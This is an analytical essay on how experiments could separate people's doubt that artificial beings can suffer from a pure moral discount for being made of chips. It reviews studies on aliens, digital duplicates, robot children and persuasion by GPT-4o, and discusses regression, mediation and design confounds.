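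None of this shows whether anyone believed that the AIs could suffer. Participants had to choose one being from each pair, so a person who thinks that nobody can wrong a machine would still have given 13 answers. Her answers might even follow the same pattern as everyone else's if she chose whichever machine seemed nicer.

Adding humans so that the experiment could measure a substrate penalty would cause a new problem. If the text says that Anna, a human, and Beth, an artificial being, both express emotions, readers will assume that Anna has emotions, but some will assume that Beth only imitates them. This wording would be fair to both, and all participants could accept it, but they would still believe that Anna and Beth differ in their capacities about as much as before.

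### Letting people infer a mind from experiments

Researchers who study animals can't ask them what they feel, so they test them for behaviour that suggests an inner life. Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, gave 652 English-speaking adults the results of such tests on imaginary aliens. The aliens came in pairs of species that were identical except for one or two findings. For example, only one species in a pair could tell apart very similar shades of red. Participants rated how conscious each species was, without being given a definition of "conscious", and chose which of two groups to save from a fire.

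The group with the ability always had ten members. If a participant saved that group, the researchers added one alien to the other group for the next participant; otherwise they removed one. Over many participants, the size of the other group should settle around the number that people find as worth saving as the ten. This gives an exchange ratio for the participants as a whole, without asking anyone to name a number.

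| Difference between the species (second experiment, 212 participants) | Aliens without the feature worth ten aliens with it |
|---|---|
| Tells very similar objects apart | 16.20 |
| Links a light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.63 |
| Recognises itself in a mirror | 12.57 |
| Has the same DNA building blocks as humans | 12.18 |
| Has red blood | 10.89 |
| Hides when caught stealing | 9.72 |

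Participants in this experiment gave the aliens an average consciousness rating of 71.91 out of 100, and many gave the maximum, even though the text did not say that any alien was conscious. Emma and Corion were explicitly said to have feelings, and Emma still received far lower ratings, though the questions were different. The aliens' main advantage is probably that they are living creatures that eat berries and dislike the cold. Nobody trained them to act as if they had feelings. In the experiments with George, a robot that could detect and show emotions, average ratings of the capacity for pain stayed below 3 out of 7. Behaviour that persuades people that an alien is conscious may be much less convincing in a machine.

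Participants tended to value a species more when they thought it was more conscious. Across the six features unrelated to self-awareness, judgments of consciousness and value were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99). Hiding after a theft was an exception, because participants took it as a sign of consciousness but did not value the hiders' lives more. So a method that convinces people that a being is conscious won't necessarily convince them that it has the kind of mind they care about.

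Mazor and colleagues varied the aliens' biology only in the chemistry of their DNA and the colour of their blood, and never compared a biological being with an artificial one. The closest they came to the question about Anna and Beth was an additional experiment with three alien species that differed only in blood colour. Participants could save 11 aliens with green blood, 10 with red or 10 with yellow. Half of the 502 participants read that scientists had found the three species to be equally conscious and to experience the world in exactly the same way. The other half read that the three species' blood had the same temperature.

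Most people saved the largest group, including 218 of the 251 who read that the aliens were equally conscious. Of the other 33, 29 saved the aliens with red blood and 4 saved those with yellow blood. In the temperature group, 23 saved the red-blooded aliens and 1 saved the yellow-blooded aliens. The statement about equal consciousness therefore did not detectably weaken the preference for human-like blood.

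The 29 participants who gave up a life for a difference in material resemble David only if they knew that the difference had no bearing on consciousness, and they may not have known. The comprehension question covered only what distinguished the three species, and nobody asked participants whether they believed that the aliens were equally conscious. So few people chose red in either group that the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the statement. It does show fairly well that about 87% of participants would not sacrifice even one extra alien for the sake of blood colour, though blood is not the material a mind runs on.

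### Copying a person exactly

An experimenter can give participants a reason to expect a being to have feelings instead of asking them to take it on trust. One such reason is that a copy with everything the original has should feel what the original feels. Allen and Caviola used this argument for digital humans, but participants still rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at about half the human level. Some of that doubt could be about copies in general, which an experimenter could test by asking about a biological copy.

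Sytsma and Snater, in *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*, asked people to imagine that scientists had scanned them and made a duplicate. For 482 participants, the duplicate was an android with a body that looked exactly like theirs and a perfect computer simulation of their brain. For the other 404, it was a molecule-by-molecule physical copy of their body and brain. The researchers did not say what either duplicate could feel. Participants rated their agreement with 25 statements about the duplicate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), where 4 was neutral and 5 meant agreeing a little.

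| The duplicate would... | Android | Molecular copy |
|---|---|---|
| see colours | 5.61 | 5.66 |
| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 |
| have emotions | 4.40 | 4.79 |
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| have memories of past events | 4.78 | 4.39 |
| be alive | 4.47 | 4.96 |
| deserve human rights | 4.46 | 5.07 |

Participants also doubted the molecular copy, agreeing only a little on average that it would feel pain or be conscious, although it has the same nerves and brain cells as they do. This doubt can't be about silicon, because the copy is made of flesh. Its pain score was 2.12 points below the maximum, about three-quarters of the android's shortfall of 2.75 points.

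That fraction is a rough guide at best. The researchers did not ask about an ordinary person, and some of the shortfall may reflect how people use a seven-point scale. They recruited participants from more than 100 countries through advertisements for a free personality test, and only 37.9% were native English speakers, so some may have misread the story. The text about the molecular copy mentioned that scientists could not duplicate a soul or any other non-physical part of a person, so a participant who believes in souls could reasonably conclude that the copy would lack something essential. Sytsma and Snater mention earlier research consistent with this, in which more religious people were less inclined to think that physical duplicates would be conscious.

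After correction for the number of tests, the two duplicates differed significantly on only three of the 25 statements, those about feeling pain, being alive and deserving human rights. Their average ratings for consciousness were almost the same. So the exact-copy story brought beliefs about an artificial and a biological being quite close together without telling participants that the two were equal. It did this partly by lowering people's confidence in the biological one.

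The remaining differences concern some of the points that matter most to moral judgments. The android's score was 0.63 points lower for pain and 0.61 points lower for human rights. This pattern would appear if participants like Clara gave the android fewer rights because they were less sure that it could feel pain. Others may have thought that human rights belong to humans, and that a molecular copy of a person is human but an android isn't.

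### Asking people who doubt less

Researchers can also keep the description the same and look for participants who are more willing to believe it. *Developmental changes in perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2021) found such participants among children. The researchers told 116 children aged 4 to 13 about a boy who pushed a character called Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. The children said whether this hurt Drew and, if so, how much, from "a teeny bit" to "a lot". The researchers then asked 157 adults the same questions.

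| How much it hurt Drew, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot) | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults | 2.27 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The gap between the boy and the robot was 0.38 points for children and 1.49 for adults. Adults thought the robot was no more capable of being hurt than a toy, although they credited it with some ability to plan, remember and control itself. As in the surveys about digital humans, they were much more willing to accept that a machine could think than that it could feel.

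Asking whether an action hurt Drew tests what children believe, so in a third experiment the researchers asked 152 children aged 4 to 9 whether it was okay to do these things to Drew. This time every child judged all three characters. The youngest children thought it somewhat worse to mistreat the boy than the robot, and the difference was clearer among those aged 7 to 9. Older children also attributed less experience, such as hunger and fear, to the robot. Children who attributed more experience to a character tended to think it worse to mistreat it (r = 0.52).

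This is the expected result if doubt caused most of the penalty and children came to doubt robots as they grew up. But the children also gave the toy bear 2.04 out of 3 for being hurt, and the researchers think it unlikely that children really believe toys have feelings. They suggest that the children may have been playing along, as people do with stories about talking bears. If so, the children may have been pretending about the robot too, and their high ratings would not be evidence of belief. The researchers point out that the children answered in a similar way about the boy, and were surely not pretending then, but they leave the question open.

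Children also differ from adults in more than their beliefs about robots. In *Becoming Speciesist*, children were much less inclined than adults to save a person over an equally smart monkey. A smaller gap between boy and robot could therefore come from a weaker preference for humans, even if children and adults had the same beliefs about the robot's feelings. Some children may also have thought it was not okay to push the robot because it might break and belonged to somebody. Adults could have thought the same had they taken part in the third experiment.

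Adults who believe artificial beings can have feelings would be a better group to study. Researchers can find them by excluding everyone who rates the two minds as unequal, as Caviola and colleagues did in their 2022 study of chimpanzees. That rule excluded about one in seven of their recruits. In a study of digital humans, it would probably exclude far more, and the people left might be unusual in other ways, such as how much they like technology.

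### What a gain in belief can cost

To measure the pure penalty P, an experimenter needs participants to believe that Beth suffers as firmly as they believe that Anna does, though they needn't be certain of it. The exact-copy story comes closer to this than the other methods, but only if both beings are copies. If the experimenter compares a copy on chips with an ordinary Anna, the doubt that people have about any copy will count against only the artificial being. If she compares two copies, she will measure P when participants only partly believe that the beings suffer, and P may be different when they fully believe it.

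The other way to equalise belief is to add detail to Beth's description until people accept it. Readers already believe that Anna feels pain, so detail that convinces them about Beth will not change what they believe about Anna. If the experimenter uses the longer text for both, the stated capacities stay equal, but the extra detail still changes how participants see Beth in ways beyond whether she has feelings. If the experimenter uses it only for Beth, the two descriptions differ in length and vividness as well as in what Anna and Beth are made of.

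In either case, the gap can shrink for the wrong reason. Suppose that David reads a detailed account of Beth's inner life. He was already sure that she suffers, so the account can't remove any doubt. But it convinces him that she is more independent than Anna, as the text about Corion's feelings did for its readers, and he gives her 15 extra points for that. His score for Beth rises from 40 to 55, and the total penalty falls from 60 to 45. An experimenter would probably conclude that a quarter of David's penalty had been doubt. In fact his pure penalty is still 60, because he discounts Beth's suffering as much as before.

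The experimenter could guard against this by measuring perceived independence as well as perceived suffering, and by telling participants that Anna and Beth are equally independent. Each such statement addresses one difference that she has thought of, but it also gives sceptical participants another claim about Beth to doubt and makes the story longer and stranger for everyone.

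## Whether statistics can remove the remaining doubt

Some participants will doubt that Beth suffers, however carefully an experimenter describes her. After collecting the answers, researchers can still try to separate the effect of this doubt from any tendency to give her less moral weight because of what she is made of. They can drop the doubters, control for belief in a regression, or run a mediation analysis. Each method requires an assumption about belief and moral judgment that random assignment doesn't guarantee.

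### Dropping the participants who doubt

In their 2022 study of chimpanzees, Caviola and colleagues excluded anyone who rated the chimpanzee's mind clearly below the human's. Every participant rated both beings, so the same people remained on both sides of the comparison. This gives a fair estimate of the penalty among people who accept the premise. Applying it to everyone requires assuming that the excluded participants, once convinced, would discount the being as much as the others did.

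This assumption is hard to defend for machines, since the people who readily accept that a machine suffers may also be the least biased against machines. Suppose that 100 participants all give Anna a score of 100, and that half of them would take 60 points off Beth's score even if they were certain that she suffers. Suppose also that most of these biased participants doubt that she suffers.

| Participants | Number | Would take 60 points off Beth even if certain | Average pure penalty |
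|---|---|---|---|
| Accept that Beth suffers | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Doubt that Beth suffers | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone | 100 | 50 | 30 |

A researcher who keeps only the 40 people who accept Beth's suffering will find an average penalty of 15 points, when the true figure is 30. She can't correct this with the scores of the other 60, because those scores combine doubt that Beth suffers with any discount applied to her suffering. The error could also go in the other direction. People who fear AI may credit machines with feelings and still put humans first, in which case those who accept the premise would penalize Beth more than the rest would.

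Excluding participants who doubt that the character suffers causes a further problem if one group reads about Anna and another reads about Beth. Almost nobody doubts that Anna suffers, so nearly all of her readers stay in the analysis, but the only readers of Beth's story who stay are those most willing to believe that she suffers. The exclusions therefore undo the similarity that random assignment created between the groups.

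An experiment in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows how much this can matter. Participants read a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado Supreme Court judge, and some also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. The endorsement lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among participants who felt politically close to Eid, it appeared to raise support by 0.26 points. The endorsement had made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who still felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative to begin with. Likewise, people who still think Beth feels everything Anna feels after learning that Beth runs on chips are probably friendlier to machines than the people who read about Anna.

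*A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that dropping people who fail the check is generally safe only if the version they read doesn't affect whether they pass. Equal failure rates don't establish this, since different kinds of people may fail in each group. The paper also gives a way to calculate how far off the estimate could be. Suppose all of Anna's readers pass and 60% of Beth's fail. The researcher needs the scores of the 40% of Anna's readers who would also have accepted Beth's suffering, but she can't tell who they are. Their average must lie between the averages of the lowest 40% and the highest 40% of Anna's scores. This range is narrow if nearly everyone scores Anna close to 100. But if an experimenter compares two copies of a person, such as an android and a molecule-by-molecule duplicate, and half or more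 of the readers doubt each one, the method sets no limits on how far off the estimate could be.

A researcher can keep the groups alike by asking people whether a simulation could feel pain before they read about Anna or Beth. The version they read later can't affect this answer, so excluding people because of it doesn't bias the comparison among those who remain. But the question may affect how people respond to what they read. Blackwell et al. cite several studies in which earlier questions changed later responses. Someone who has just said that simulations feel nothing may be reluctant to protect one afterward.

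### Controlling for believed capacities

A regression lets researchers keep all participants in the analysis. It estimates how much moral judgments of two beings would differ among participants who gave both the same ratings for suffering and intelligence. Allen and Caviola conclude that low concern for digital humans comes mainly from doubt about sentience. They base this partly on such a regression, fitted to the ratings of digital humans and chimpanzees. Each extra point on the suffering slider was associated with 0.65 more points on the harm slider, and each extra point of intelligence with 0.12 more.

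However, a steep slope doesn't show how much of a gap belief explains. That also depends on how far apart the beliefs are. Allen and Caviola did not publish this calculation, but their averages from before the survey's second stage allow a rough version of it:

harm gap = 83.9 − 44.4 = 39.5

explained by suffering = 0.65 × (87.3 − 53.7) = 21.8

explained by intelligence = 0.12 × (57.2 − 76.6) = −2.3

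remainder = 39.5 − 21.8 + 2.3 = 20.0

The first number in each bracket is the chimpanzee's. The intelligence term is negative because participants thought digital humans were smarter than chimpanzees, which should have raised concern for digital humans. Beliefs about suffering and intelligence account for about 19.5 points, or half the gap. Doubt therefore explains much of the gap, but this supports Allen and Caviola's conclusion less strongly than the slopes suggest.

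It is also weaker than the earlier estimate that doubt explains about five-sixths of the gap between digital and biological humans. That estimate assumed that people scale harm one for one with suffering, as Clara does. With the regression's slope of 0.65, the harm score falls by less when belief falls, so belief explains less of the gap.

The 20 points do not estimate the pure penalty. The averages for the two beings come from different halves of the sample, but this matters little because the researchers split participants at random. A bigger problem is that they fitted one slope to both beings, and to ratings from before and after an AI model tried to change participants' minds. If concern follows perceived suffering more closely for digital humans than for chimpanzees, one slope will fit neither well.

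The chimpanzee differs from the digital human in species as well as material. Someone who favours humans and counts a digital human as one would rate it higher, which would hide part of any penalty for being made of chips. Comparing the digital human with a typical biological human instead, assigned the maximum score on every slider, leaves a similar remainder of about 23 points. But participants didn't rate a typical human directly, because the survey defined the top of each scale as a typical human's level.

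### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

The remainder depends heavily on whether 0.65 is the right slope. There are good reasons to think it is too low and equally good reasons to think it is too high.

Participants can misread the question, move the suffering slider carelessly or be unsure where on the scale their view belongs. Random errors like these make belief about suffering look less closely related to concern than it is. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with swimming pool deaths, which rise on days when people buy more ice cream, because both depend on the heat. In their simulation of 120 days, controlling for the recorded temperature removed the relationship. Controlling for people's imprecise ratings of the heat only reduced the correlation from 0.49 to 0.33, so ice cream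 still seemed to matter. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a false relationship of this kind in 92% of the runs.

The same thing could happen in a survey of people exactly like Clara. The label would lower their estimates of Beth's suffering, the slider would record those estimates imprecisely, and the regression would leave a gap that makes them seem to care less about her suffering because of her chips. Westfall and Yarkoni show that larger samples make such false findings more likely, because even a small leftover relationship becomes statistically significant.

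Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than noise. With random noise, the true slope is roughly the fitted slope divided by the reliability. At a reliability of 0.8, the slope for suffering rises from 0.65 to 0.81, and the remainder falls from 20 points to about 14.5. The slider's reliability may be lower than that, since Westfall and Yarkoni treat 0.8 as a conventional standard for a whole scale and about 0.4 as fairly typical for a single question.

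But the slope could also be too high, for a reason that Simonsohn (2022) explains with an example in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*. Suppose that weekly quizzes make students study more, and that students who love maths also study more. If two students studied for the same number of hours and only one had quizzes, the other probably loves maths more. Comparing students who studied for equal hours therefore makes the quizzes look less effective than they are.

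Suppose two participants both set the suffering slider at 70. One is rating a chimpanzee, for which the average is 87, so she may be rather unsympathetic to animals. The other is rating a digital human, for which the average is 54, so he may be unusually sympathetic to machines. His sympathy probably raises his harm rating too, regardless of how much he thinks the digital human can suffer. Matching participants on the slider therefore overstates the average person's concern for digital humans and understates the remaining gap in harm ratings.

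The table shows how the remainder changes with the assumed slope for suffering, with the slope for intelligence held at 0.12. The figures are no more reliable than the rough calculation above.

| Assumption about the suffering slope | True slope | Explained by belief | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of it comes from general sympathy | 0.49 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| It is correct | 0.65 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
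| The slider has a reliability of 0.8 | 0.81 | 25.0 | 14.5 |
| The slider has a reliability of 0.65 | 1.00 | 31.3 | 8.2 |
| The slider has a reliability of 0.52 | 1.25 | 39.7 | about 0 |

In the last row, doubt explains the whole gap. This would require the harm score to fall faster than belief in suffering. That is odd for someone like Clara but natural for people who give a being no weight until they are fairly confident that it feels something. Sympathy and noise probably both affect the ratings, so the errors may partly cancel, but the averages don't show by how much.

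Researchers could use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how much general sympathy it would take to change the conclusion, but they would still have to judge whether participants are that sympathetic. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) develops a formal version of this analysis for randomised trials, where the main threat is often a hidden factor that affects both the in-between variable and the outcome. Measurement noise is easier to deal with, because researchers can ask several questions about Beth's suffering and estimate the reliability from how well the answers agree.

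### What a mediation analysis estimates

A mediation analysis would split the effect of a label into an indirect effect, which passes through belief, and a direct effect, which does not. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, define these effects using combinations of label and belief that never occur. To find the direct effect, for example, researchers would need to know how participants would judge Beth if they knew that she runs on chips but believed about her feelings exactly what they believe about Anna's. Researchers can estimate this effect only by assuming that no unmeasured factor affects both belief and judgment, and they cannot disprove this assumption from their data.

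Changing people's beliefs by experiment may not remove the doubt. A researcher could measure how much the label lowers belief that Beth suffers, then convince a randomly chosen group that she does and measure how much this raises their concern. Imai and colleagues show that multiplying the two averages can give the wrong estimate of how much the label lowers concern by changing belief, because the people whose beliefs the label changes may not be those whose judgments depend on belief.

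Suppose that half of the participants accept that Beth suffers and judge her only by her suffering, so they give her 100. The other half think she feels nothing, and they would give 40 to anything that isn't human, whatever it feels. The average score for Beth is 70, so the total penalty is 30 points. The label lowers average belief by 50 points out of 100. Each point of belief raises concern by half a point on average, because only the first half of the participants respond to it. The researcher multiplies 50 by a half and concludes that doubt causes 25 of the 30 points. In fact, doubt causes none of them, because the doubters would still give Beth 40 if they believed she suffered.

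*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better design for experiments on fictional election candidates. In one experiment, participants choose between candidates whose party the researchers have set at random. A separate group sees the other facts about each candidate and guesses the party. Because this group never chooses a candidate, guessing can't affect the choices. Under assumptions like those above, researchers can estimate how much of the effect of a candidate's race comes from what people infer about the candidate's party.

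A version for Beth would tell one group that she suffers a great deal, tell another that she suffers little, and ask a third to guess how much she suffers. But many participants would doubt what they are told about Beth, while voters have no reason to doubt a party label.

### When an AI argued for digital humans

The second stage of the 2024 survey gives some evidence about what happens when beliefs change. Allen and Caviola randomly assigned participants to discuss either chimpanzees or digital humans with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They instructed the model to argue that harming the being would be as bad as harming a typical human. Participants explained their harm ratings in writing, exchanged four rounds of messages with the model, and then saw their original ratings and could change them.

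| Average rating of digital humans | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| How bad it would be to harm one | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| Intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 |

Moral concern rose along with belief in suffering, as we would expect if doubt had been holding it down. A separate analysis, also by GPT-4o, suggested that participants wrote mostly about whether the beings could suffer. The change in ratings adds to the evidence from the regression, which mostly compares people who already held different beliefs. Someone with a lifelong dislike of machines presumably still had it twenty minutes later, so it is harder to attribute a change in her ratings to that dislike.

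The harm rating rose by 12.5 points, but the regression predicts a rise of only about 7 from the increases of 10 points in perceived suffering and 3.7 in perceived intelligence. The regression slope may be too low, which would happen if the slider ratings were noisy. Or the model may have changed participants' moral views directly, since the researchers had asked it to argue about how wrong the harm is as well as whether digital humans can suffer.

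Allen and Caviola also ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the conversation's effect on harm ratings came through changes in suffering ratings. They report an indirect effect of 0.60 points for digital humans (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.25) and 5.92 for chimpanzees (3.40 to 8.50). At face value, changes in perceived suffering explain only about a twentieth of the 12.5-point rise for digital humans, which would be evidence against doubt being the main obstacle.

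These figures are hard to reconcile with the ratings. The perceived suffering of digital humans rose by 10 points and that of chimpanzees by only 2.7, so one would expect the indirect effect to be larger for digital humans. The harm rating for chimpanzees rose by 3.7 points, less than the 5.92 that supposedly passed through belief. This is possible if the conversation also lowered concern for chimpanzees in some other way, but it's unclear how an argument in their favour would do so. The figures would make more sense if they were swapped between the two groups, though the published results don't indicate a mix-up. The data are public, so the analysis can be rerun, but until then the 0.60 is weak evidence in either direction.

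Allen and Caviola warn that demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, probably explain some or much of the change. Participants read four rounds of arguments for one conclusion, and the survey then showed them their old answers and invited them to revise them. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing each group's change with that of people who had discussed the other being. This comparison removes any general tendency to raise ratings the second time, but not the pressure to agree with the AI about the being it had just defended.

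Politeness may also have played a part. Participants who rated the AI one point more respectful on a seven-point scale raised their harm rating by about 4 points more on average. A courteous opponent may be more persuasive, or people who liked the AI may not have wanted to contradict it. Allen and Caviola planned to question the same people about a month later, which would help distinguish these explanations because answers given to please someone should fade sooner than real changes of mind.

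Even if every change was sincere, the average participant still rated digital humans' capacity to suffer about 36 points below the human level after the conversation. The rise in concern therefore shows what happens when people move partway towards accepting the premise, but leaves open how they would treat a digital human whose suffering they fully accepted.

A better experiment could vary the strength of the arguments participants read for Beth having feelings. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends replacing the usual mediation analysis with one based on experimental design. Simonsohn describes a proposal of this kind by Bullock and Green, in which researchers use several treatments that should change the in-between variable by different amounts, then check whether the outcome changes to match. Some participants might read a short argument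 that simulations can feel, and others a long one that answers common objections. If concern for Beth rose in step with belief, and a straight line through the results reached Anna's score at full belief, the results would suggest little or no pure penalty. But the arguments would have to affect concern only by changing beliefs about Beth's feelings, so they could not mention how people ought to treat her.

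## Which comparison isolates the material

Even if the arguments convinced every participant that Beth suffers exactly as Anna does, a lower score for Beth might not be due to her chips, because she also differs from Anna in many other ways, or participants may assume that she does. To isolate the effect of the material, a researcher has to choose the two beings more carefully.

### What else changes with the material

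| What changes besides the material | How it could lower the artificial being's score | One fix |
|---|---|---|
| Species | People favour humans | Compare two beings that are both non-human |
| Body | People care more about beings that look human or alive | Give both beings the same outward body and vary only what controls it |
| Origin | People may give less weight to a being that somebody manufactured | Have scientists build both beings, one from living cells and one from chips |
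| Familiarity | People know humans and animals from life, and sentient machines mostly from films | Use two beings that are equally new to everyone |
| Backup copies | People may assume that somebody can restore a machine | State that nobody can copy or restore either being |

The body matters more for Beth than for a humanoid robot. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, point out that artificial minds may exist entirely within computers, with no body at all. Lacking a body may be enough to make people doubt that a being has feelings. The philosopher Joshua Knobe, in Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, describes a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner in which people thought that God could think, remember and plan, but not feel pleasure, pain or fear. People judge digital humans in much the same way. Nobody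 thinks God runs on silicon, so some of the doubt about Beth could come from her having no body. (Believers may of course have theological reasons for their answers about God.)

*The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes a 1960 remark by Watanabe, who claimed that a machine made of protein might be conscious but one made of vacuum tubes and transistors could not be. He added that a conscious protein machine would no longer be a machine but "a man-made animal". For Watanabe, the material mattered and being manufactured did not. Someone who thought only origin mattered would rate the protein machine as low as the computer. An experiment that includes only born humans and built robots can't distinguish these two views, because the humans and robots differ in both origin and material.

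Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, asks whether a robot is "dead" if its body is destroyed but all its data are stored online. He avoids the problem by counting only complete destruction as a breach of a robot's right to life. Even a fire story that rules out backups may not convince every reader, since people know how easily files can be copied.

These are probably not the only differences. People might also dislike robots in jobs where they expect human contact. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in a supplementary experiment and found that participants still preferred humans when the robots did purely mechanical work away from customers. Participants also preferred humans in another experiment, even after being reminded of advantages such as a robot's superior memory.

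### A grid of beings and materials

A researcher can control for the preference for humans by varying the kind of being and its material independently. In a hypothetical experiment, participants read about a human, a pig and an alien, each in a biological and an artificial version. The two versions of each being have the same stated capacities. Participants rate how bad it would be to harm each one, from 0 to 100.

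| Kind of being | Biological | Artificial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Pig | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Alien | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The following rules produce all six scores. Every being starts with 80 points. Participants add 20 if they count it as human, subtract 20 if they count it as an ordinary animal, and subtract 20 if it is artificial. They count Anna as human, so she scores 100. They don't count Beth as human, and she loses 20 points for being artificial, so she scores 60. The digital pig loses 20 points as an animal and 20 as an artificial being, so it scores 40.

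A researcher who ran only the human row would find a gap of 40 and might put all of it down to chips. The pig row lets her correct this:

gap in the human row = penalty on material + preference for humans = 40

gap in the pig row = penalty on material = 20

preference for humans = 40 − 20 = 20

The pig row removes the preference for humans because neither pig is human. Frank may care less about pigs than about people, but that lowers the value he gives both pigs equally. The two pigs also need to match only each other, so the experimenter doesn't have to persuade anyone that a pig feels as much as a person. If second-hand reports of similar exchange ratios for digital pigs and digital humans are right, a preference for humans probably explains little of either ratio.

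The subtraction can still go wrong, for example because participants may not count a simulated pig as an animal. The simulated pig would then avoid the 20-point deduction for animals and score 60, the same as the biological pig. The results would show no penalty on material, although every participant still applied it. This is a realistic worry, given the possible bias against animals that Caviola and colleagues noticed. It is less likely to affect the alien row.

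People may also discount artificial beings by a proportion instead of a fixed number of points. Suppose they count Beth as human and cut every artificial being's score by a quarter. The human pair would score 100 and 75, the pigs 60 and 45, and the aliens 80 and 60. The gaps would be 25, 15 and 20. Subtracting the pigs' gap from the humans' would suggest a 10-point preference for humans, even though Beth lost no points for failing to count as human. Dividing each artificial score by its biological counterpart would show the uniform discount, because the result is 0.75 in every row. In the original grid, the same division gives 0.60 for the humans, 0.67 for the pigs and 0.75 for the aliens. A researcher who sees only one row can't tell which kind of discount people applied.

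More importantly, the grid doesn't remove doubt about which beings can suffer. Clara is surer that a pig feels pain than that a simulated pig does, so her answers would show a gap in the pig row even if she didn't discount any suffering. Participants would have to rate how much each of the six beings can suffer, including the biological ones, even though researchers might think those answers are obvious.

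An experiment on a much simpler question shows why experimenters shouldn't skip the human comparison. Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* discusses a study by Fiala, Arico and Nichols about Jimmy, a simple robot with a camera, wheels and grasping arms, and Timmy, an ordinary undergraduate. Each correctly picked out a box by its colour, and participants then ticked the statements they agreed with. Only 28% ticked that Jimmy "saw green", but only 57% ticked it for Timmy, so the low figure for Jimmy isn't enough on its own to show that people deny sight to robots.

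Something about the question made participants less likely to say that the character saw the color, for both Jimmy and Timmy. When Sytsma repeated the study with a blue box, 42% said that Jimmy saw blue and 67.5% said so of Timmy. When the wording was "saw the blue box," slightly more than half chose it for Jimmy. A researcher who assumed that everyone would say Timmy saw the color would have put the original gap between the two at 72 points instead of 29.

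### Robot babies and robot flytraps

The experiments closest to the grid concern sensations. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) told participants that a Japanese company had built robots of silicon and steel that were indistinguishable from their living counterparts in looks and behaviour. The counterparts were a human baby, a koala, a praying mantis and a Venus flytrap. The robot baby cried when pinched, crinkled its nose when a fly landed on it and filled its nappies. Participants read, for example, that a bee had stung both Jane, a two-week-old baby, and her robot double, Jane-R. They then rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that each felt pain. Other questions covered itches, warmth and pressure.

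McLaughlin and Rose analysed the answers of 81 people in one study and 170 in another. Participants attributed sensations to the organisms much more than to the robots (partial η² = 0.76, where 1 is the maximum). More people attributed sensations to the Venus flytrap than to the robot baby. A preference for humans can't explain this, because the flytrap is less like a human than the robot baby is in every respect except material and origin. McLaughlin and Rose suspect that people see a plant's make-up as closer to their own, but say this still needs testing.

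The design rules out species and outward appearance as explanations, but not origin. The company built the robot babies to imitate babies, as training for teenagers, so a participant who knew this could easily explain the crying without pain, whereas nobody built the flytrap to imitate anything. Every participant also rated the robot first and the organism second, after reading a text that emphasized how different their materials were, which may have encouraged them to rate the two differently. About a quarter of participants said the story was not possible.

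In the second study, participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who passed were generally less willing to attribute feelings to the robots, so the doubt doesn't seem to be just a gut reaction that people drop when they think harder.

The ratings measure which capacities participants believed the beings had. Participants read that the beings behaved alike, but they were not told that the beings felt alike or asked how wrong it would be to harm them. McLaughlin and Rose would expect the moral answer to follow directly from these beliefs, since they hold that mental abilities alone confer moral status. They also write that a person who destroyed a robot baby should not face a murder charge, because no mental life would have ended. Anyone who agreed with them on both points would hold the same view as Clara.

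### Brains in robots and computers in people

The philosopher Bryce Huebner varied the body and the controller separately. In one experiment, 95 people read about a being that behaved like a human. It had either a human or a robot body, and either a human brain or a computer processor. Each participant judged one of the four combinations on a five-point agreement scale.

Participants attributed simple beliefs, such as that two and two make four, about equally to all four beings. But they were significantly more willing to attribute pain to the human with a brain than to any of the other three, and their answers about those three did not differ detectably. Eleven of 25 participants agreed that the human body with a processor felt pain, and 8 disagreed. For the robot body with a human brain, 9 of 23 agreed and 7 disagreed.

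The comparison between the two beings with human bodies best isolates the material, because they differ mainly in what their minds run on. Having a processor instead of a brain lowered ratings of pain and, in another experiment with 109 people, ratings of happiness. The type of body made a detectable difference only to ratings of pain, and only when a brain controlled the body. Scientific American summarized the results more simply, saying that people were more likely to ascribe consciousness to a being that looked human, whether it had a brain or a processor. That may still be right, because only about 25 people judged each being and the tests could easily have missed moderate differences. Readers could also wonder how a human body came to have a processor in it, and whether its owner had ever been an ordinary person.

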